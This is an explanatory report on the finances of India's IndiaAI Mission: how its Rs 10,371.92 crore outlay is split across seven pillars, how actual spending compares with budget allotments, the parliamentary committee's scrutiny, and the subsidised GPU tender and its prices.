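# The IndiaAI Mission: How India Funds Its AI Programme and Its AI Governance

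## What the IndiaAI Mission is and how its money was divided

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main spending programme for artificial intelligence. The Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a spending ceiling of Rs 10,371.92 crore. The Mission has seven components, which the government calls pillars, ranging from subsidised computing power to student fellowships. According to PIB's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a release from the government's press office, the money is to last five years, and private companies are to help build the computing infrastructure.

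Indian budgets use the units lakh (one hundred thousand) and crore (ten million). The outlay is about 103.7 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the March 2024 rate of roughly 83 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, one crore was worth about $120,000.

In its announcement on the Prime Minister's website, PMINDIA, the Cabinet justified the programme as a way to promote technological sovereignty and create skilled jobs. Later government documents link it to Viksit Bharat 2047, the goal of making India a developed country by the centenary of its independence. For instance, PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) treats wide access to computing power and data as necessary for spreading AI's benefits in line with that goal.

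The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the Mission. IndiaAI, an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry, handles the day-to-day work. This structure affects the accounts because money has to pass from the ministry to the division before it reaches a startup, a university or a cloud company.

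IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the post of IndiaAI Mission chief executive had been vacant since Abhishek Singh left the ministry. The government appointed Saurabh Vijay, who also remains head of the authority that runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026).

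### The seven pillars and their shares

The approval documents of March 2024 gave only the total budget. The government revealed how the money was divided among the pillars late that year, when the junior minister Jitin Prasada answered a question from the opposition MP Sajda Ahmed. The business newspaper Mint noted that the government had not disclosed the division before. The amounts below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply of 20 December 2024 to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

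| Pillar | What it is for | Outlay (Rs crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to 10,000 or more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre, now called Foundation Models | Large general-purpose AI models built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups, from first product to commercial sale | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
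| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform (AIKosh) | A single site for data on which to train AI | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration, at 1% of the seven pillars | 102.69 | 1.0% |
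| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | **100%** |

Compute, models and startup finance account for almost 82% of the outlay. The mission is mostly an industrial programme, and its largest sums go towards getting Indian companies and laboratories to build AI.

Safe & Trusted AI has about $2.5 million for five years, and the compute pillar has 223 times as much. An analysis on the personal site veda.ng notes that the safety pillar's budget is about a fifth of the overheads line. The comparison is accurate, but chips cost much more than checklists, so a small share could still be enough for a small job. However, the job has grown since the Cabinet fixed the total, some twenty months before MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines, and the division of the money has not changed. Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, a policy note for the Indian think-tank IMPRI, gives identical figures from a 2026 parliamentary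 reply.

One pillar did change its name and, to some extent, its character, though its allocation stayed at Rs 1,971.37 crore. In March 2024 PIB described the Innovation Centre as "a leading academic institution" that would develop models and retain top researchers. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, now calls the pillar Foundation Models in *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. That description covers large models and smaller ones specialised by field, and no longer mentions an institution.

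### From outlay to actual expenditure

A figure for the Mission's money can mean at least six different things, and press releases seldom make clear which. Following one rupee (100 paise) of the outlay through the Mission's first financial year, April 2024 to March 2025, helps to distinguish them.

At the start, the Cabinet has only set a ceiling on what MeitY may spend over the life of the scheme, and no account holds the money.

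Each year the government allots part of the ceiling in its budget, an amount called the **budget estimate**. Mint reported that the first one, in July 2024, was Rs 551.75 crore, or 5.3% of the ceiling.

Towards the end of the year, the finance ministry updates that figure to reflect the scheme's progress and publishes a **revised estimate** alongside the next budget. Informist's *Amid DeepSeek shock, IndiaAI Mission gets INR 20 bln for FY26* (2025) put it at Rs 173 crore (1.73 billion rupees). This is about 1.7 paise for every rupee of the mission's approved outlay, and it is still a forecast.

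A **release** is MeitY's transfer of money to the IndiaAI division, the first point at which cash moves. The division can hold the money until a recipient has met its conditions or a supplier has sent a bill, so a release does not prove that anyone has bought anything.

The government publishes **actual expenditure** last, in budget documents released almost a year after the financial year closes. For 2024–25 it was Rs 19.24 crore, according to the budget table in *India AI Mission* (2026), a note by Takshashila, a Bengaluru policy institute. That is less than 0.2% of the mission's total approved budget.

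The other 99.8 paise can still be spent. An allotment that a ministry doesn't use lapses at the end of the year, but the ceiling stands, and later budgets can draw on it. The first figure is low because there was little to pay for. When MeitY answered the Rajya Sabha in December 2024, nine months after the approval, it had just closed bidding for the supply of GPUs. It was still consulting on how to finance startups and build models, and for the datasets platform it had a plan and a list of features.

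The sixth term, **sanction**, causes the most confusion. To sanction support is to promise it to a particular project, usually for future use. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous Models, 237 Projects Backed* (2026), a news agency report on a parliamentary reply, the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, or 9.3 million hours' use of a single chip. Projects may use those hours, which are billed only as they are used.

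The more than Rs 1,100 crore in subsidies that Takshashila's February 2026 note describes as "disbursed" by the compute pillar is almost certainly sanctioned support. In the note's own table, actual spending in the first year and the whole revised estimate for the second add up to about Rs 819 crore for all seven pillars, so the compute pillar alone could not have paid out Rs 1,100 crore. veda.ng, citing a Rajya Sabha reply of 13 February 2026, puts the cash that IndiaAI had received by 9 February at Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay.

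Rajani Ashokrao Patil, the member who put the December 2024 question, asked how much of the money each pillar had used. MeitY replied with each pillar's outlay and a list of activities. According to veda.ng, the February 2026 reply also left out spending by pillar, though it gave outlays by pillar and cash received by year. The account of the three smaller pillars below therefore covers what the Cabinet set aside and what the government reports as results, but not what those results cost.

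### Datasets: AIKosh

AIKosh is the Mission's public library of data and models. Before it existed, Sachdeva writes, Indian datasets were scattered across ministries, universities, hospitals and companies, and engineers spent much of their time collecting and checking them. MeitY looked at established sites such as Hugging Face, the American model-sharing platform, before settling on a design. It opened AIKosh on 6 March 2025.

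Anyone can browse the site, but only institutions can add to it. Contributors choose one of three access levels. Open data is free to download, restricted data is visible but can be downloaded only with the contributor's consent, and private data is available only to people the contributor approves.

The collection has grown fast from about 300 datasets and 80 models when it opened. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a fact sheet dated 30 December 2025, listed over 5,500 datasets, 251 models, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads. By 2 August 2026, Sachdeva found 13,970 datasets, 329 models, 26,951 users and 55,706 downloads.

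These numbers are less impressive as ratios. Downloads since launch average about two per registered user and about four per item on the site. The per-item figure is slightly lower than in December because the number of items has grown somewhat faster than downloads. Sachdeva mainly criticises MeitY for never setting a target for the platform and for publishing nothing on whether the data proved useful. She names two model builders, the startup Sarvam AI and the academic consortium BharatGen, as users of AIKosh data, but doesn't say how much of their training data came from it. She also doubts that anyone could have checked the quality of so many additions in so short a time.

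Privacy is the harder problem because the Cabinet approved a platform for non-personal data, but some of the most valuable data for AI starts out as records about people. In July 2026 IndiaAI signed a two-year agreement with the Ministry of Ayush, which oversees traditional medicine, to add anonymised health research data to AIKosh. ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* (2026) reported that the deal involves no financial commitment and gives practitioners and researchers in the field access to the Mission's computing power. Anonymised records can still contain details that identify someone. According to veda.ng, the news site MediaNama has complained that MeitY has published no adequate procedure for removing such details.

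The ministry has begun to work on this. Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reported in July that the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was considering a "data trust" at that engineering institute. A data trust is a secure host that lends out an industry's data under fixed rules of use. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported that MeitY launched a handbook on 31 October on how to share data for AI training while protecting privacy. The trust was only an idea in July, and the handbook does not itself clean any data.

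### Skills: fellowships and labs

FutureSkills has Rs 882.94 crore, more than four times the outlay for datasets. It offers fellowships to students who work on AI and sets up Data and AI Labs, which teach basic courses in subjects such as data annotation (labelling the examples AI systems learn from).

PIB's December 2025 fact sheet says that the pillar supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These figures are targets, since the same fact sheet says that just over 200 students had received fellowships by July 2025. A year later the total was 686 fellowships across 178 institutions, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), or about 5% of the 13,500 planned. More than two years into the Mission, that total was still below the 900 fellowships a year that MeitY had spoken of in December 2024 for engineering students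 alone. The government has since opened the scheme to students of medicine, law and other subjects, which should widen the pool of applicants. Nearly a quarter of the awards, 162, have gone to students from Tamil Nadu.

Fewer labs have also been delivered than approved. Informist reported a target of 80 labs for the year to March 2026, but ANI's *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous AI Models Selected* (2026) reported in July 2026 that 27 had been established. The government has approved another 543 at vocational institutes and polytechnics in smaller cities, and the brokerage Kotak Neo, in *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*, put 188 labs in the pipeline. PIB's fact sheet had already given a higher figure of 31 launched labs in December 2025. The two sources most likely counted different sets of labs, since MeitY's original plan listed exactly 27 labs at centres of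 a state training institute, while PIB also included labs with industry partners.

### Applications

The Application Development Initiative, with Rs 689.05 crore, funds AI for specific public problems, usually through competitions. MeitY opened the first in August 2024, on themes that included healthcare, agriculture and disaster management, and received 900 entries. A second, on preventing cybercrime, drew 263 responses.

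ANI, citing a reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, reported that the Mission had held 11 national hackathons and challenges by August 2026. These had produced 62 prototypes, and public bodies had put 20 AI solutions to use. Among the results of the three smaller pillars, these 20 solutions come closest to something a citizen might notice. ANI did not name them or say how many people use them, so a tool used in one district office may count the same as a national service.

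Officials have also drawn up a list of 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, which may give later competitions better problems to work on. The government has approved 58 AI centres of excellence, to be run with the states and industry partners. By August 2026, it had started work on 22 of them, in 13 states and territories. In its reports on the centres, ANI does not give their cost or say whether the money comes out of the Mission's outlay.

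## Three Union Budgets: what was promised, allotted and spent

Three Union Budgets, the central government's annual budgets, have together allotted the Mission Rs 3,551.75 crore, about a third of its outlay. By the end of December 2025, three-quarters of the way through the second financial year, MeitY had spent only Rs 276.10 crore, or 2.7% of the outlay.

The yearly figures below come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the twenty-fourth report of Parliament's cross-party Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. A demand for grants is a ministry's request to Parliament for its share of the budget. The committee questioned MeitY about its request in February 2026 and presented the report on 16 March.

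| Financial year | MeitY asked for (Rs crore) | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | Due with the next budget | Not yet published |

The finance ministry gave MeitY everything it asked for in the first two years, but only half in the third. Most headlines said that the government had halved the Mission's budget, which is true if one compares the budget estimates for 2025–26 and 2026–27. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), a note for the research institute PRS Legislative Research, instead compares the new allotment with the revised estimate for 2025–26 and finds a rise of 25%. Both calculations are correct, but neither uses what MeitY actually spent in 2025–26, which should be published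 only with the budget of February 2027.

Even less spending data is available for 2026–27. Business Standard's *Skill development, corporate affairs ministries top H1 FY27 underspenders* (2026) reported in November that only 19 of 47 major ministries had used more than 45% of their allotments in the first half of the year. Those figures are totals for each ministry, so they don't separate the Mission's spending from that of MeitY's other schemes.

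Parliament can also add money during the year through a supplementary grant. The appropriation bill it passed in August 2026 was for overspending in the year that ended in March 2023 and had nothing to do with AI. It covered Rs 196 crore on the railways and Rs 53,871 crore on debt repayment, according to IANS's *Parliament approves Appropriation Bill for 2023 excess spend* (2026).

### The Rs 800 crore that nobody had yet spent

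Some coverage of the 2026 budget treated the revised estimate of Rs 800 crore as money spent. TICE News' *Budget 2026* reported "Only 40% Of FY26 Outlay Utilised", where the 40% is Rs 800 crore divided by the Rs 2,000 crore outlay. ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) likewise drew a conclusion about "actual utilisation" from the downward revision. Menon's chart also lists the Rs 800 crore as actual expenditure, although a note underneath says the revised estimate is used as a stand-in.

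The revised estimate of Rs 800 crore was a forecast, which the finance minister tabled on 1 February 2026, two months before the financial year ended. A month earlier, actual expenditure stood at Rs 256.86 crore, which was 32% of the revised estimate and just under 13% of the original allotment.

Spending in 2024–25 also gives reason to doubt the forecast, because MeitY spent only about a ninth of the Mission's revised estimate that year. An error on that scale is unlikely to happen again, since the Mission had far more under way by early 2026. But by 31 December 2025, MeitY as a whole had spent 64% of its revised estimate for the year, twice the Mission's rate.

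### Squaring the spending figures with the cash releases

IndiaAI had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng's account of Question 1668 in the Rajya Sabha. This seems to contradict the committee's table, in which spending over the two years totals Rs 276.10 crore.

Different cut-off dates probably explain most of the gap. The committee's figure covers spending up to 31 December, and the Rajya Sabha's runs to 9 February, forty days later. If the two series measure the same thing, MeitY released about Rs 125 crore in those forty days, or Rs 3.1 crore a day, compared with a little over Rs 0.9 crore a day in the previous nine months. This increase fits with MeitY's statement to the committee that work had "accelerated in recent months". It also came just before the India AI Impact Summit, an international event that MeitY held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February.

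The two series may not measure the same thing. Indian government accounts record cash as it leaves the treasury, so a grant to IndiaAI probably counts as MeitY's expenditure even before IndiaAI spends it. On 3 February 2026, the agencies that carry out MeitY's schemes held Rs 2,987.30 crore of that year's grants unspent, according to the Standing Committee. MeitY told the committee that under rules in force since April 2022, such balances return to the treasury at the end of the financial year. Some of the Rs 400.94 crore may therefore have gone back on 31 March.

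This may also explain a small mismatch in 2024–25, the first year. veda.ng reports that IndiaAI received about one-eighth of the revised estimate, which would be nearly Rs 22 crore, while the budget papers show Rs 19.24 crore. Rounding could explain the difference equally well.

Subtracting the first year leaves about Rs 380 crore received in 2025–26 by 9 February. If releases continued at Rs 3.1 crore a day until the end of March, the missing full-year total would be roughly Rs 540 crore. Ministries often hurry to spend in March, so the true figure could be higher, but reaching Rs 800 crore would have taken Rs 8.4 crore a day after 9 February.

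### What is left for the last two budgets

Two budgets remain in the Mission's term, for 2027–28 and 2028–29. How much they would have to provide depends on the assumptions made about the two figures that are not yet final.

| Assumption | Spent after three budgets (Rs crore) | Share of outlay | Needed in each of the last two budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY spends all of the Rs 800 crore and the Rs 1,000 crore | 1,819 | 17.5% | 4,276 |
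| 2025–26 closed at about Rs 540 crore, and MeitY spends all of the Rs 1,000 crore | 1,559 | 15.0% | 4,406 |
| IndiaAI received nothing after 9 February 2026, and MeitY spends all of the Rs 1,000 crore | 1,401 | 13.5% | 4,486 |

Even under the generous assumptions in the first row, the Mission would need Rs 4,276 crore in each of two consecutive years. That is more than four times its current allotment and about a fifth of MeitY's entire budget for 2026–27.

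The problem eases slightly because, according to MeitY's evidence, the FutureSkills pillar has funding for eight years, although the Mission lasts five. Even if all of that pillar's Rs 882.94 crore were spent after March 2029, the last two budgets would still need about Rs 3,835 crore each. They would need more than that in practice, because the pillar is already paying for fellowships.

A jump of this size is possible. MeitY's programme to subsidise semiconductor factories spent Rs 638 crore in 2024–25 and then Rs 2,886 crore in the first nine months of 2025–26, because companies it had approved years earlier had started to meet the conditions for payment. The Mission would need a similar queue of projects ready to draw money. Otherwise the government will have to extend the Mission or spend much less than the outlay, which is only a ceiling.

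### A single line in the budget

The 2026–27 allotment is not divided by purpose. In the table of schemes that MeitY gave the committee, the IndiaAI Mission is item 5.1, with one figure and no entries below it. The same table divides the semiconductor programme into five entries, including a separate amount for modernising a laboratory in Mohali, and the production subsidies for electronics manufacturers into two.

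When Parliament voted the Mission Rs 1,000 crore, the budget table did not show how much would go to models, GPUs, startups or responsible AI. The pillar split published in 2024 covers the whole five years and does not fix any single year's spending. If MeitY followed it exactly in 2026–27, the Safe & Trusted AI pillar would get just under Rs 2 crore, but the allotment leaves MeitY free to spend more or less than that. Having a single budget line lets officials move money to whichever pillar is ready to spend it, which matters in a programme that has had trouble spending its money. It also means that outsiders can't tell whether a pillar has been delayed or abandoned.

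The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology also asked for the roadmap of investments in AI during a separate inquiry, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). MeitY answered with the seven pillars and their five-year totals.

### The targets attached to the money

For its budget examination, the committee received two sets of targets from MeitY, one for the Mission as a whole and one for 2025–26.

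| Pillar | Target for the whole Mission | Target for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10,000 or more GPUs, a marketplace for AI services, and a further 3,000 GPUs in "sovereign" infrastructure | 10,000 GPUs, the marketplace and a private cloud |
| Foundation Models | At least 15–20 models, with capacity of more than 100 billion parameters | Four hackathons, data for 12 languages, and improvements to existing models |
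| Datasets | Data curation units in 50 ministries or departments | Units in 30 |
| Applications | 25 applied AI projects | 5 projects |
| FutureSkills | 13,500 students and 570 labs | 1,000 full-time students and 120 labs |
| Startup Financing | 1,050 startups | 100 startups and 5 industry-led projects |
| Safe & Trusted AI | An AI Safety Institute, plus tools and checklists | A framework for ethical AI and eight tools |

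MeitY told the committee that it had already met "many" of the 2025–26 targets, without naming them. These presumably include the compute target, since Menon cites official figures of more than 38,000 GPUs by December 2025, nearly four times the target. FutureSkills has not met its targets for the year, as even its cumulative totals of 686 fellowships and around 30 labs fall short of them.

The 2025–26 targets also differ from those the government published when it asked for the money. *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*, a blog post by cerai from the time, says the official list of expected outputs for that year included 20 curation units, 80 labs and 25 startups. The list MeitY later gave the committee has 30, 120 and 100. These increases are odd in a year when the money fell by 60%, and MeitY does not mention the earlier numbers in its reply.

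The committee's report contains no 2026–27 targets for the Mission, although MeitY set targets for other schemes that year. It promised to upgrade 50 main links and connect 20 new district centres on the National Knowledge Network, which connects universities and government offices, and to support 200 startups through its Rs 90 crore programme to promote the IT industry. The Mission has eleven times as much money as that programme, but when asked about the Mission's targets, MeitY gave the list for the year that was about to end.

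Even the better targets mostly count things set up or people enrolled. A ministry can open a curation unit that curates little, and the "eight tools" for ethical AI could be research prototypes that no company uses. None of the Safe & Trusted AI targets includes testing a model the Mission has paid for.

### Why the money has gone unspent

MeitY told the committee that the first phase of the Mission went into building institutions, consulting interested parties and settling guidelines, and that activity had since picked up across several pillars. This explanation is convincing for 2024–25, because the Mission had little ready to pay for by December 2024.

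This explanation works less well for 2025–26. MeitY already knew how far the preparations had got when it asked for Rs 2,000 crore for that year, and it then spent about an eighth of the sum in nine months. The underspending seems to reflect a poor forecast as much as a slow start. MeitY's explanation also doesn't name any pillar, contract or tender that ran late. For semiconductors, by contrast, it named the legal agreements that companies were slow to complete, and for electronics subsidies it gave the value of the claims still under scrutiny.

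MeitY added that the February summit had "contributed to adjustments in expenditure planning and utilization". The Tribune reported that the government spent Rs 65 crore on the summit. That is about 8% of the revised estimate, but more than three times what the Cabinet set aside for Safe & Trusted AI over five years. MeitY did not say in its reply whether the Mission paid the full amount.

The design of the compute pillar probably held spending down too, although MeitY didn't give this as a reason. As veda.ng points out, private cloud companies own most of the chips, and the Mission subsidises approved users who rent time on them. Adding a GPU to the pool costs the government very little until somebody uses it, so the pillar with the largest outlay could exceed its headline target several times over with almost no government spending.

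MeitY told the committee that the finance ministry cut MeitY's 2025–26 budget after a mid-year review because spending was low in the first two quarters, and that the Mission was among the schemes responsible. MeitY also explained that the finance ministry sets each new allotment by looking at past spending, existing commitments and the approved size of projects. A scheme that spends slowly therefore gets less the next year, regardless of the ceiling Cabinet approved.

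Low spending does not always lead to a smaller allotment, though. In 2024–25 the semiconductor programme spent only 9% of its original allotment, yet its allotment rose slightly the next year and reached Rs 8,000 crore in 2026–27. This is probably because the government has already promised to pay a share of chip factories' costs and will have to make those payments. The finance ministry has less reason to reserve money for a subsidy on GPU time that users may not take up.

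TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reported that officials called the lower figure part of a deliberate strategy, while outside experts warned that India would fall behind without much larger and steadier public investment. Policy Circle's *Budget 2026* makes an argument similar to the officials' about MeitY's whole budget, describing it as adjusted to what the ministry has shown it can carry out.

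Some evidence supports this. When the committee asked which schemes MeitY had prioritised for 2026–27, the ministry named five, including semiconductors, electronic components and cyber security, but not the IndiaAI Mission. Takshashila also found that all 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech were about using it in fields such as farming and education, not building it.

But MeitY, which runs the Mission, had asked for Rs 2,000 crore. If halving that was a strategy, it was the finance ministry's. MeitY also told the committee that it would request more money for its schemes later in the year, which would be unlikely if it had wanted the lower figure all along. More likely, the finance ministry declined to set aside money it expected to get back, and officials afterwards described the result as a plan.

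The Mission could not use most of its Rs 2,000 crore allotment in 2025–26, so another Rs 1,000 crore in this budget would not necessarily have bought more AI. The experts may well be right in their warning about what India needs in the long run.

### What the parliamentary committee made of it

The committee questioned MeitY's officials on 24 February 2026, four days after the summit closed. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, a member of the ruling party, congratulated them on the event and then asked them to explain the reduced allotments and poor use of funds. Members asked why procurement of the promised 10,000 GPUs was late. MeitY was advertising 38,000 GPUs at the time, so the members may have been asking about chips that the government would own. The minutes do not include the officials' replies.

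In its recommendations, the committee called it "a matter of concern" that MeitY had failed to convince the finance ministry to grant the funds it needed. But according to the committee's own table, the finance ministry gave the Mission every rupee MeitY requested in 2024–25 and 2025–26, and MeitY left most of it unspent, which suggests that the problem was spending the money rather than obtaining it. The committee seems to have partly recognised this. It noted that the Mission had used only 32% of its revised estimate and asked MeitY to explain the low spending, evidently not satisfied with the reasons it had already heard. For another MeitY body, the National Informatics Centre, it advised spending the original allotment well so that enough money would follow at the revised stage.

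Its remarks on the Mission are brief and rather scattered. It had "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model" but did not spell them out. It noted that India spends 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, below the global average. It listed hardware prices, delays in global supply chains and data centres' use of power and water as significant issues, and it told MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts, among others.

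In its recommendation on the Mission, the committee did not ask MeitY to publish spending by pillar or to set targets for 2026–27, and it did not mention responsible AI. The failure to ask for spending by pillar is the most surprising omission, because the committee's task was to examine the budget, and without those figures it could not say which part of the Mission was underspending.

### A tax holiday outside the Mission

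The 2026 budget also offered the AI industry support that does not appear in the Mission's accounts. It exempts foreign companies from tax on cloud services they provide from data centres in India. The exemption lasts until 2047, which is also the target year of the Viksit Bharat goal.

Suppose an American cloud company serves a customer in Germany from servers in Mumbai. Without the tax holiday, India's tax authorities might treat the servers as a taxable business presence and claim a share of the profit. The holiday removes that risk. But Menon notes that the foreign company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit would normally be taxable in India.

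A further rule applies when the foreign company and the Indian data centre belong to the same group. Such groups can shift profit out of a country by having one member undercharge another, and tax authorities often dispute the prices. The budget sets a "safe harbour" of 15% on cost. If the data centre costs Rs 100 crore a year to run, it can report a profit of Rs 15 crore and the authorities will accept the figure.

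The Mission subsidises computing power for Indian startups, researchers and public bodies in the name of technological sovereignty, whereas the tax holiday rewards foreign companies for placing their servers in India. The terms Menon lists do not require those companies to reserve any capacity for Indian users. India could still gain from construction, jobs and taxes paid by the data centres themselves, and Indian companies might benefit as landlords. The Tribune reported that large Indian firms announced plans at the February summit to invest over $100 billion in AI infrastructure and digital services, around 80 times the Mission's outlay, but announced plans are weaker evidence of spending than even a budget estimate.

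Parliament also has more control over the cost of the Mission, which has a ceiling and is funded by annual vote, than over the cost of the tax holiday, which has neither. The holiday's cost will depend on how much profit foreign companies would otherwise have had to declare in India over two decades. The government has continued to build on the holiday with a bill to simplify tax compliance for foreign companies that use Indian data centres. *Lok Sabha Passes Appropriation Bill 2026 Amid Opposition Protests* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman introduced the bill in August 2026 and that the industry association Nasscom welcomed it. The parliamentary committee had been more cautious in March, when it listed the tax holiday, along with power and water, among the issues on which MeitY should seek outside advice.

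## The subsidised GPU pool

The compute pillar, the Mission's largest, mostly subsidises the rental of privately owned GPUs. Approved users rent them through a government website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal, at prices capped by tender.

### The tender and its prices

IndiaAI published the tender on 16 August 2024. It invited proposals and was not an offer to buy anything, according to the tender document quoted in Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024). Successful bidders would join a panel of approved suppliers for 36 months, which Indian officials call empanelment. Each had to make 1,000 chips available within six months of signing.

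More than 50 companies attended a meeting for prospective bidders, according to Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. Some complained that the terms shut out smaller firms, so MeitY lowered the minimum turnover for bidders, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. MeitY also moved the deadline from September to November.

Nineteen companies bid. MeitY invited 13 of them to present to a technical committee, found ten eligible and opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ten included the Reliance group's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and smaller cloud companies such as E2E Networks.

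The bidders quoted a price for each type of chip and each length of rental. Whoever quoted the lowest price for a chip, known as the L1 price, joined the panel first. The others could supply the same chip only if they matched that price. For example, E2E Networks quoted the lowest rates for the H100 SXM, an Nvidia chip that many companies use to train AI models. It charged Rs 170 an hour for one chip, or Rs 149 an hour for a month's rental, Rs 139 for six months and Rs 130 for a year.

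The panel stayed open after the first round. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) that it would invite new suppliers every quarter and that their prices could not exceed the existing L1 rates. The second round, in May 2025, brought in seven bidders and several new chips.

The table shows on-demand prices for a single chip in rupees per hour. The last column shows the May 2025 price after a 40% subsidy, the largest the Mission normally provides.

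| Chip | Market price, as given by MeitY | L1 price, January 2025 | L1 price, May 2025 | User pays after 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 SXM | Not given | Not offered | 323 | 194 |
| AMD MI300X | 378 | 210 | 168 | 101 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 480 | 170 | 153 | 92 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 645 | 140 | 140 | 84 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110 | 64 | 58 | 35 |
| Nvidia L4 | 221 | 50 | 45 | 27 |

The official rate of about Rs 65 an hour is an average over a very mixed pool of GPUs. A team training a large model on H100s would pay Rs 92 an hour at the 40% rate, the figure Bose (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*, reported from a parliamentary reply.

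MeitY told the Rajya Sabha in February 2025 that the bids averaged Rs 115.85 an hour, 42% below market prices, according to *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). This probably overstates the discount. MeitY put the market price of eight H100 SXM chips at Rs 11,208 an hour, almost three times what eight single chips would cost at its own market price of Rs 480 each. E2E's bid of Rs 1,360 looks like an 88% discount when compared with the Rs 11,208 price.

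Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports a more cautious benchmark from MeitY, a global price of $2.30 to $3 an hour (roughly Rs 200 to Rs 260 in early 2025). By this measure, the tender cut the price of an H100 by 15% to 35% before any subsidy, and the subsidy then took up to 40% off the reduced price.

The bidding worked less well where few companies competed. In January 2025, the lowest bid for eight PCIe H100s was Rs 9,966 an hour, seven times the price of eight of the faster SXM chips. Four months later, a rival offered the eight PCIe chips for Rs 2,008 an hour.

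In the second round, many of the new low prices came from Cyfuture, a company that was not on the first panel. The price tables in the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) show that Cyfuture undercut the January price by exactly 10% on five types of chip, including the H100 SXM, and by exactly 20% on the MI300X. It seems to have taken a round percentage off MeitY's published prices. Users benefit from the lower prices, but such bids reveal little about what an hour of computing costs to supply.

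### Who can use the pool and who pays

IndiaAI sets separate eligibility criteria for researchers, startups, students, small businesses and government bodies. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), a publication in a sufficiently prominent journal, or 150 citations in all. The criteria for startups include recognition from the industry department, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of Rs 50 lakh or funding of Rs 1 crore.

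After registering, the user submits a project proposal with a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimate of the computing needed. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run eight chips nonstop for 26 days. Larger requests go to a committee, which takes applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. The user then has 30 days to start, or the approval lapses.

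Under the 2024 tender, IndiaAI pays only for services that approved projects have used, so it can pay less than it sanctioned. For example, a startup might be approved to run a machine with eight H100s for 500 hours, or 4,000 GPU-hours. At the panel price of Rs 1,224 an hour for the machine, the full bill would be Rs 6.12 lakh, of which the Mission would promise up to Rs 2.45 lakh. If the startup stopped after 300 hours, the bill would be Rs 3.67 lakh and the Mission would owe only Rs 1.47 lakh. The remaining Rs 98,000 would stay in the records as sanctioned support but would not be paid.

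Teams training foundation models get better terms. The Mission covers 100% of their computing costs, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, which cites a Moneycontrol report. But the same article puts the subsidy for the startup Sarvam AI at Rs 98.68 crore on a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40%. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* later put Sarvam's compute support at Rs 246.72 crore, the whole bill. The figures are compatible if the Mission covers the full bill but counts only 40% of it as a subsidy. The rest might then be tied to the convertible instruments through which the government is to acquire a small stake, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. None of the three reports describes this split.

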